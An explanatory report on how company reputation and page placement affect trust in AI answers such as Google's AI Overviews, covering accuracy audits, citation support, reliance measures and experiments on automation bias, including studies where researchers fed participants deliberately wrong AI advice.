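# How company reputation and page placement affect trust in AI answers

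## What AI answers are and how often they are right

An AI answer is a reply to a question, written in ordinary sentences by a language model, which is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce more text. Unlike people who open a chatbot such as ChatGPT, people who type a question into Google generally aren't looking for an AI answer, but for many questions Google now shows one above the links. Google's familiar name and the answer's prominent place may lead people to accept claims they would otherwise question. Whether that would be a mistake depends a good deal on how often the answers are right, because it is reasonable to believe a source that is rarely wrong.

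### From ranked links to written answers

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of about ten web pages, each with a link and a short extract, and readers decide which to open. For some questions, Google later added a box above the list, which it calls a featured snippet. The box shows a passage in the web page author's own words, followed by a link to the page, whereas ordinary results put the link first.

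In 2024 Google began to put its own text, called AI Overviews, in that place. AI Overviews are a type of AI summary, meaning an AI-written answer on a search results page. ("Answer box" covers both AI summaries and featured snippets.) The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes this as Google's change from curator of information to publisher. According to figures that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected from Google and earlier research in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the feature reached seven countries in 2024 and 229 countries and territories by 2025, and more than two billion people now see it. Users cannot switch it off, but after a search they can select a filter that leaves only text links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

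According to Google's *AI features and your website*, Google shows an AI summary only when its systems determine that it would add something to the ordinary results. The software then often splits the question into related searches. In Google's example, a question about fixing a weedy lawn leads to extra searches on herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing weeds. The software fetches pages from Google's index, and a version of the company's Gemini model uses them to write the summary, which appears with links to web pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

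According to Google's documentation, its models find further supporting pages while they are already generating the response, so a link beside a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from that page. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the system writes first and looks for matching sources afterwards, though the study's data could not show whether it does.

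A featured snippet goes wrong when the software picks a bad page or a misleading passage. The writing step in an AI summary also allows a new kind of error, in which the software finds the right page but misreports it. When testers asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the summary linked to the organisation's own website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction.

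### Who the reader is trusting

An AI answer can involve three parties: the maker, which trained the language model; the deployer, which offers the system to users under its own name; and the cited site, which published the page that the answer links to. If a bank runs an assistant on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is the maker and the bank is the deployer, and customers may never learn that OpenAI is involved. With AI Overviews, Google is both maker and deployer, and the cited site may be a hospital's website, a newspaper or a stranger's Facebook page.

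Readers can easily credit Google for the quality of other people's pages. Google earned its reputation largely by ranking those pages, which is a different skill from writing correct sentences. It can be just as hard to tell who is responsible for a false answer. A German court held Google liable for false AI Overview answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

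A company name, logo or web address can serve as a source cue, a sign of who is speaking that people use to judge a claim without examining the claim itself. Researchers measure the effect of such cues on stated trust and on acceptance. Stated trust is how trustworthy people say an answer or its source is, usually on a rating scale. Acceptance is taking the answer's claim as true, and it shows in a changed belief, choice or final answer. The two can differ, since a person may give AI answers a low trust rating in a survey and still copy a date from one into a school essay.

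### How often AI summaries appear

Estimates of how often AI answers appear range from under a tenth of searches to nearly all of them, mostly because researchers chose different searches. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 queries that were popular or rising at the time. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran several sets of queries in December 2025, including 5,000 that real users had typed. Agnoli and colleagues used long health questions in September 2026.

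| Type of query | Share with an AI summary | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trending, spring 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| The same, phrased as questions only | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending, December 2025 | 8.1% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Representative queries from real users | 51.5% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Shopping keywords | 17.4% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Requests for explanations, from a Reddit forum | 94.6% | Grossman and colleagues |
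| What a named US politician is known for | 93.8% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Health questions | 96.4% | Agnoli and colleagues |

The figure of about half is the best guide to ordinary searching. Trending queries are an unusual sample because sports made up 51% of those that Xu and colleagues sent, and Google seems to withhold summaries while news is fresh. The wording of a query also matters. In the same data, queries beginning with "how" produced a summary 84.3% of the time, and those beginning with "who" did so 47.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people who type whole questions know less about the topic and rely more on the answer. If so, the summaries are reaching the readers least able to catch a mistake.

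### How often the answers are right

Oumi, an AI start-up, ran the most widely reported accuracy test at the request of The New York Times. It put 4,326 questions to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test models. One language model compared each of Google's summaries with the known answer. A second, Oumi's own, compared every claim in the summary with the passages Google had linked to. Staff checked a small sample of the verdicts by hand.

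Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Between the two rounds Google had made a newer model, Gemini 3, the default for AI Overviews, as Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reported. Support from the cited pages got worse over the same months. In October, 37% of the correct answers came with links that did not fully back them up, and in February 56% did. Multiplied out, the share of summaries that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%. (Oumi gives 39% for the second round.)

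The drop may be less serious than it looks, because the two measures cover different amounts of text. Oumi scored accuracy only on the answer to the question, but it scored support on every claim in the summary. A summary that gives the right date but adds one incidental claim not found in any linked passage counts as correct but not fully supported.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi fairly replied to the first objection that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their SimpleQA result on a corrected version made by Google. The second objection stands. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which makes the set harder than everyday searches, and that it designed the set for models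 without web access. The newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour has the same weakness, since it applies the error rate on these questions to all of Google's five trillion searches a year. Oumi also did not test whether people would have done better with the ordinary links, some of which are wrong too.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google moved AI Mode, its conversational form of search, to a newer model on 12 November 2026. All the audits described here came before that change. The last change of model in AI Overviews raised accuracy but lowered support, so the next one may not improve both.

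### Unsupported is not the same as false

Xu and colleagues measured whether cited pages supported the claims in AI summaries, not whether the claims were true. They broke 7,491 summaries into 98,020 separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. None of the cited pages mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4%. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. However, the researchers could not read pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim marked unsupported in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

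A claim that no cited page mentions may still be true, because the model may have learned it in training or taken it from a page that the summary does not list. A cited page can also fully support a false claim. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating contest for technology journalists, with himself as the winner. A day later Google ranked him first among such journalists and cited his victory. An audit that checked only whether sources supported the answer would have passed it. Similarly, in the data that Grossman and colleagues gathered, a summary named the boxer Jake Paul as the winner of a fight that had not yet taken place. Only one of the several sources it cited, a satirical sports account on Facebook, had said so.

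A false claim misleads whoever believes it, while a true claim without support misleads nobody but leaves readers no way to check it. Few readers follow the links, and those who do and find no support for the claim cannot tell whether the answer is wrong or just badly sourced.

Audits differ widely in the share of claims they found to be supported. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, which implies that 89% had it. Oumi found support for 67%, and Agnoli and colleagues estimated 57% for health questions, with a margin of more than ten points either way. The first two figures probably differ partly because Xu and colleagues searched whole pages for support, while Oumi checked only the text fragments that Google's links pointed to. Agnoli and colleagues attribute their low figure partly to harder questions. None of these figures is an error rate, and press reports that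 treat them as one overstate how often the summaries are wrong.

### Shifting answers and uneven sources

An accuracy figure is an average over answers that change from one search to the next. Grossman and colleagues ran the same 100 queries twice at the same moment and compared the lists of sources, using a score that runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists and gives more weight to the top of the list. Ordinary Google results scored 0.86 and AI Overviews 0.69. Trivial rewording, such as "what's" for "what is", lowered the scores to 0.74 and 0.49. When the sources changed, the text of the summary tended to change too. The sources change more over longer periods. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, repeated their queries after two months and found that only 18% of the pages behind AI Overviews appeared in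 both runs, compared with 45% for ordinary search. One good AI answer is therefore weaker evidence that the next will be good than one good answer from a reference book would be.

Studies seem to disagree about the quality of the sources that AI Overviews cite. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite government, educational and popular sites less often than ordinary search results link to them. But Xu and colleagues, who scored websites for credibility from 0 to 1, found an average of 0.73 for cited sites and 0.61 for everything on the first page of results. That first page included social media, video and forum sites, which made up half of its links. The cited sites scored slightly lower than the top result alone, at 0.74 compared with 0.78. Most people look at little beyond the first few results, so the comparison with the top of the page is more useful, and AI Overviews have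 no advantage in it.

### Health and contested questions

Each SimpleQA question has one short answer, and a summary either contains it or does not. Health questions seldom have a single short answer, and a response can be true in every sentence but still leave out a symptom that means someone should go to hospital.

Agnoli and colleagues tested AI Overviews on 3,611 questions from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. A summary might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, and most of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content. Errors were less common than omissions. For 2,065 of the summaries,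 the physicians had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those summaries contained one. In emergencies, 94.9% of the relevant summaries advised seeking care with appropriate urgency.

The marks are probably somewhat harsh. HealthBench questions have a median length of 31 words, physicians wrote the marking schemes with longer chatbot replies in mind, and a language model did the marking. The main results held for the shorter questions, though. The study also confirms that support and truth are different. How well the cited pages backed a summary was unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness, and summaries with no citations scored about as well as the rest.

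Contested questions may have no agreed answer to score against. Grossman and colleagues put 1,000 debate questions to Google, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming, and 33.4% of the summaries opened with a yes or a no. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) raises a similar concern about conspiracy theories. Across the AI search systems that Kirsten and colleagues tested, answers to questions that called for "yes", "no" or "neither" changed in up to 27% of cases when the researchers asked again five minutes later. Two people with the same question could therefore read opposite answers, each at the top of the page and under the same company's name.

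## How to tell whether trust matches accuracy

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the accuracy of the answers. A person's trust is calibrated if 90% of the answers they consider 90% likely to be right are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Google's AI summaries are 91% accurate on SimpleQA, so people have good reason to trust them a lot, though not completely, on questions of that kind. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier research on automation in using "over-trust" for trust that exceeds a system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it.

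A person can be perfectly calibrated and still miss every error. Someone who gave each of Google's summaries a 91% chance of being right would be correct on average but would not know which 9% to reject. To find the errors, they would have to notice something wrong in an individual answer, such as a result reported for a fight that has not yet taken place.

People also need a way to learn how accurate a source is. In *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, Gulati and Oliver (2026) point out that operators of industrial machinery get formal training and see over time how reliably a machine performs. They argue that chatbot users rely largely on fluent wording and a confident, responsive manner, which even an inaccurate system can have. Someone who asks a chatbot for a date, for example, may never find out if the answer was wrong.

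### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the act of following an AI's advice. Relying on a factual claim means accepting it. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.

The over-reliance rate is F, the share of wrong answers that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is 1 − H, where H is the share of right answers that they accept. An overall acceptance rate mixes H and F. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, eight of which reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not measure whether they were right to agree.

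H and F often rise together, because people who become more willing to accept answers in general will accept more of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well observers pick out a signal from noise, separates this general willingness from the ability to tell right from wrong:

- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of zero means people accept wrong answers as often as right ones, and a higher d' means they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means people lean towards accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them. The formulas assume that right and wrong answers each produce a bell-shaped spread of impressions,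 that the two spreads are equally wide, and that right answers seem more plausible on average.

If a small study tests only four wrong answers and people accept all of them, F is 1 and z(F) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to add one half to the number accepted and one to the total.

### An invented example

Suppose a company publishes 1,000 answers, of which 910 are right. One group of readers sees them under an unknown name, and a similar group sees the same answers under a famous name. The acceptance rates below are invented.

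| | Unknown name | Famous name |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 728 of 910 (80%) | 819 of 910 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 54 of 90 (60%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Right answers rejected | 182 | 91 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 36 | 18 |
| Answers handled correctly | 764 | 837 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Criterion, c | −0.55 | −1.06 |

With the famous name, readers judge 73 more answers correctly, because they accept 91 right answers that they would otherwise have rejected and 18 more wrong ones. This net gain occurs even though they accept a third more errors and are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by ten to one.

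The answers were the same under both names, so the name gave these readers no information. Relying on it was a bad reason to accept more answers, and it improved their results only because readers who saw the unknown name were rejecting so many right ones. Readers who accepted every answer without thinking would have handled 910 correctly, more than either group, so accepting more answers is not harmful in itself.

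Real people also reject a lot of good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Those rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were slightly able to tell good advice from bad, but were reluctant to take either. In one of the datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 87% of the time, so taking more of its advice would have helped them.

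These people had already committed to an answer, which probably made them harder to persuade than someone who searches because they do not know the answer. The finding is good evidence that under-reliance exists, but weak evidence of how common it is among people reading AI summaries.

### When to check an answer

The totals in the example count every mistake as equally harmful. Let B be the benefit of accepting a right answer, C the harm of accepting a wrong one, and p the chance that the answer is right. Accepting an answer without checking is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and ignoring it is worth nothing. Accepting therefore makes sense only if p is greater than C/(B + C).

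In a pub quiz, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked is 50%. For a drug dose, a wrong answer might do 20 times as much harm as a right one does good, which raises the threshold to 20/21, or about 95%. A source that is right 91% of the time falls short of that, so its answer about the dose needs checking. A reader can accept its answers unchecked only when the harm from a wrong answer (C) is less than about ten times the benefit of a right one (B).

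Checking an answer also takes effort. A check that always exposes errors avoids an average loss of (1 − p)C, which is 1.8B for the drug dose. But because a person can also avoid that loss by ignoring the answer, checking the dose is worthwhile only if the effort amounts to less than 0.91B. A quick check can be worthwhile even above the threshold.

Whether the famous name helps readers depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Readers who see it accept 91 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones than the other group, so they are better off only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about five times the benefit of a right one. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, both groups would have done better to ignore the answers, and readers who see the famous name lose nearly twice as much as the others.

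The value of p also has to suit the question. An average over short factual questions says little about a question on medication.

Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for accepting an answer without checking it, based on the source's accuracy and the stakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. For example, readers with the same d' (ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) as the unknown-name group might use a source that is 91% accurate. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as doubting a right one, they should accept almost every answer. If it is 20 times as bad, they should accept only about 19% of the right answers and 7% of the wrong ones without checking.

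### Disputes over what counts as appropriate

Most researchers agree that people should rely on AI "appropriately", but they disagree about what that means. The common definition is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that it judges people by information they could not have had. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI is wrong this time, the common definition counts a sensible decision as over-reliance. In the paper's other example, an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the common definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other.

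The paper's preferred standard is strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. This is fairer to the person but harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how well the AI and the person would each do and decide what information the estimate may use.

The loan example applies less well to factual questions. Repayment depends partly on chance, but a fact such as the year a cellist joined a hall of fame is already settled, and a reader can look it up. The objection about hindsight still applies to any single answer. Over many answers, H and F describe a reader's general policy, and whether that policy was good depends on the stakes. It is reasonable to count each accepted error as over-reliance without blaming the reader for every one.

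Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found that the common definition can produce contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow the advice too little. But researchers who sort the mistakes often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people follow it too much.

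Guo and colleagues look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree. They compare how often people side with the AI to how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They then split the lost payoff into the part lost by following the AI too often or too rarely and the part lost by following it in the wrong cases. This resembles the split between criterion and sensitivity, but it weights mistakes by the payoff lost. Siding with the AI when the person's own judgement was about as likely to be right reduces the payoff only slightly, though the common definition would count it as a full error.

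Schemmer and colleagues object to counting answers that people already agreed with. A reader who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will agree with an AI answer that says so without relying on it. To exclude such cases, they ask people for an answer before showing the AI's advice. They then report how often people who were initially wrong switched to right advice, and how often people who were initially right resisted wrong advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used this approach and ten used the common definition. The other two assessed whether the AI's influence on the final decision was beneficial or detrimental.

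Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's shows whether the AI changed their minds, but it also makes them think about the question first, which someone searching Google may not do. Comparing people who read the AI's answer with a separate group who answer without AI avoids this problem, but shows only the AI's average effect.

Another definition counts reliance as appropriate if people follow the AI more when it expresses more confidence. According to *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), many studies using this measure found that people's reliance became better calibrated but their task performance did not improve.

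### What a study has to include

To show that a company's name or an answer's position on the page misled people, a study needs to present the same answers under different names or in different positions. It also needs to include both right and wrong answers, and to measure whether people accept them, not just how much people say they trust them.

If researchers compare real Google answers with real answers from an unknown start-up, people may accept more of Google's because more of them are correct. To rule out this explanation, researchers need to show the same text to randomly chosen groups and change only the company name or the text's position on the page.

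A study needs both right and wrong answers to detect both under-reliance (rejecting right answers) and over-reliance (accepting wrong ones). If a study used only wrong answers, a warning that halved how often people accepted them would look like a success, even if it also halved how often people accepted right answers.

Even a study with all of these features shows only that the company's name changed which answers people accepted. Trusting a name may or may not be a mistake in daily life, depending on how accurate each company's answers are. If well-known companies usually give better answers, it is reasonable to consider the name, even though the name doesn't predict accuracy in an experiment that puts every name on the same text.

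The share of wrong answers also matters, and experiments often use a much larger share than people would normally see. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), half of the AI's answers were wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues also chose their examples so that the AI was right half the time. If only 500 of the 1,000 answers in the invented example were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, readers who saw the unknown name would judge 600 answers correctly, and readers who saw the famous name only 550. At those rates, the famous name helps only if more than two-thirds of the answers are right. If a study reports H and F separately, others can redo the calculation for a more realistic accuracy, although people may behave differently when errors are rare.

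Scores that combine the two rates can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people did not get better at correcting wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

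All of these measures work best when an answer is either right or wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a written answer can be partly correct, and that a reader may believe one sentence and doubt the next. If an AI summary makes four true claims and one false one, recording only whether a reader accepted the summary doesn't show which claims they believed. Researchers can find out by planting known errors and asking about each claim separately.

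### Why ratings, clicks and changed opinions are not enough

Ratings are easy to collect, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used self-reports alongside behavioural measures. But what people say about an AI predicts only part of what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

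Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI. Among people whose first answer was wrong, the share who switched to correct advice was 29.6% without the highlighted words and 38.9% with them. The groups' average trust ratings were practically the same, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7.

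The opposite happened in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented AI system. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, people's rating of how well it was justified rose from 2.8 to 5.5 out of 7, but their acceptance of wrong answers rose only from 78.2% to 82.8%. Acceptance of right answers rose from 67.2% to 78.2%. The criterion moved from about −0.61 to −0.86, so people were more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Their d' was below zero with or without explanations because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Someone who saw only the ratings would greatly overestimate how much explanations affected acceptance.

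A click on a source link does not show whether a reader trusts the answer. People may click out of doubt or out of interest, and those who do not click may be convinced or may not care. When answers in the same experiment came with links but no explanation, people clicked a link about as often for wrong answers (27.9%) as for right ones (28.2%). A fall in clicks after a search engine adds AI summaries therefore cannot show that readers have been misled.

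If people read an AI summary on a contested question and move towards its view, the summary has persuaded them, but this doesn't show over-reliance because there is no agreed answer to check their views against. When a claim has a known answer, comparing people's beliefs before and after reading measures how far they accept it. Even then, a small rise in belief in a false claim may be a sensible response if the source is usually right.

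## Automation bias: accepting a machine's wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. Researchers first described it in aviation in the 1990s, when cockpit computers were taking over tasks such as plotting fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots flying with such computers and used the term for errors people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

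Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they act on a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite better evidence. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

A reader of an AI answer makes a commission error by believing a false statement and an omission error by missing something the answer left out. For example, a parent searching for advice on a child's fever may not think to check for a stiff neck if the AI summary does not list it as a warning sign.

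### The flight simulator experiment

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave them instructions. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

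Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Although the gauge or map that contradicted each wrong instruction was on the same screen, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six, and only one student followed none.

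The aid still improved the results overall. On the 88 events that it handled properly, students with the aid responded correctly to 83 and those without it to 72. On the other 12, students with the aid responded correctly to about 6 and those without it to about 12. Students with the aid therefore gave 11 more correct responses on the first group of events and about six fewer on the second. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events, they would have done better without it.

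In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students do the task alone or in pairs, and working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error. Teaching students about the two errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not help them notice unannounced events. One likely reason is that a wrong instruction directs a person to a particular gauge, while nothing prompts them to look when an event goes unannounced.

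### Complacency and saving effort

Complacency is lax monitoring by someone who assumes nothing is wrong, and it can occur without any automated aid. The students without the aid watched the same gauges for more than an hour and missed almost nothing, so boredom or general carelessness can't explain why the students with the aid missed so much.

Automation bias also differs from a sensible decision to save effort when the stakes are low. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes "cognitive offloading", such as using a calculator for part of a problem, from "cognitive surrender". Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes cognitive surrender as accepting an AI's answer uncritically in place of one's own reasoning. But Shaw and Nave write that even surrender is "not inherently irrational", because the system may be better at the task than the person.

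In the simulator, a glance at the gauge would have exposed each mistake, but the joystick task needed constant attention and even a glance took some away. The students' behaviour was therefore less careless than it looks. Failing to check is most clearly a mistake when the check is easy, the person knows the machine is fallible, and the error matters.

### Preferring machines or people

Algorithm appreciation means following the same advice more readily when it comes from a machine than when it comes from a person. Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better than people. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people show both, depending on the context.

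Both ideas concern how people choose between advisers, whereas automation bias concerns how a machine's answer affects a person's own checking. Someone who prefers a doctor's advice to a chatbot's can still accept the chatbot's answer when no doctor is available.

Aversion can also exist alongside automation bias because aversion often depends on noticing mistakes. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people avoided betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. People who do not check a machine's answers notice few of its mistakes, so they have little reason to become averse to it.

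### Rating a machine low and following it anyway

On average, Skitka's students thought about 82% of their aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were. Yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. All but three of the 40 students with the aid said it was less than fully reliable, and all but one of those whose responses Skitka analysed followed at least one wrong instruction. Most must therefore have doubted the aid but still made an error by following it.

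This is less contradictory than it seems. A student can give a low rating without knowing which instructions are wrong. The rating is also a general opinion, given afterwards and at leisure, whereas students decide whether to press a button in the middle of another task, with an answer already on the screen.

### Finding information in videos

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the recent experiments with language models, described in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*. They had 917 people in the United States and Britain answer 8,253 questions about news and history videos on YouTube, such as what the thieves dropped during the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some participants had videos of under a minute, and others had longer ones of up to five minutes.

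The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first had only the videos. The second also had a chat assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos and gave accurate answers. The third had the same assistant for two rounds of three questions, but in the third round the researchers, without telling participants, instructed it to give plausible wrong answers, which it did more than 90% of the time.

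Møller and colleagues also recorded whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. For the longer videos, the shares of correct answers were roughly as follows:

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Accurate AI | 93% | 85% |
| Misleading AI | 81% | 17% |

The accurate assistant helped people most, and the misleading one reduced their accuracy most, when they had not watched the relevant part. The pattern was similar for short videos, where the misleading assistant lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points among those who had not watched and 9 points among those who had.

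The table may not isolate the effect of watching the video, because people chose whether to watch, and those who skipped it may have been less careful in other ways. The assistant also made people more likely to skip it. Without AI, people watched the relevant part before giving 75% of their answers. In the round with the misleading assistant, they did so for only about 40% of answers about longer videos. Across both columns, a little over 40% of the answers about longer videos in that round were right.

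Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every condition, and only modestly lower when people had not watched the relevant part of the video. Møller and colleagues find it alarming that people misled by the assistant were about as confident as everyone else. But people without AI were overconfident too. When they had not watched the relevant part of a longer video, they were right only half the time, yet felt nearly as confident as those who had. The assistant therefore did not create the overconfidence, but its false answers made the consequences much worse.

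Some people became suspicious. People asked the assistant and then checked the video for 15.7% of questions about short videos when the assistant was misleading, compared with 7.9% when it was accurate. For longer videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. Most people had less reason to check by the third round, because the assistant had been right in the first two. Over the three rounds, the share of answers people gave using only the assistant rose by 15 percentage points for short videos and 17 for longer ones.

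These participants were paid crowdworkers, and a wrong answer about the Louvre did them no harm, so skipping the video was a reasonable way to save effort. Their confidence is harder to excuse, especially as they had to choose to use the assistant's chat window. Videos take longer to check than web pages, so people might verify written answers more often. However, Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) also found over-reliance on wrong answers when people used a language model for ordinary searches.

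### Puzzles that people could solve themselves

Shaw and Nave tested whether people would also give up their own reasoning. They used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, the assistant gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. The last two figures include the puzzles on which people did not consult the assistant, nearly half of the total.

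People who consulted the assistant followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. They had some ability to tell right advice from wrong (sensitivity d' of about 0.62) but leaned heavily towards accepting both (criterion c of about −1.14). The 79.8% is somewhat too high as a measure of the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

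Unlike in the video experiment, access to the assistant made people more confident. Their average confidence was 77.0% with it and 65.3% without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave ran two further experiments. One put people under time pressure, and the other paid them for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in both.

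Here, each additional standard deviation of stated trust in AI multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. A low opinion of AI therefore offers some protection, but the simulator results show that a person who holds one can still follow most of a machine's mistakes.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors had access to error-free recommendations, while the other half had access to a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. About 70% of the doctors consulted the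 model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on a marking scheme for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three where both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

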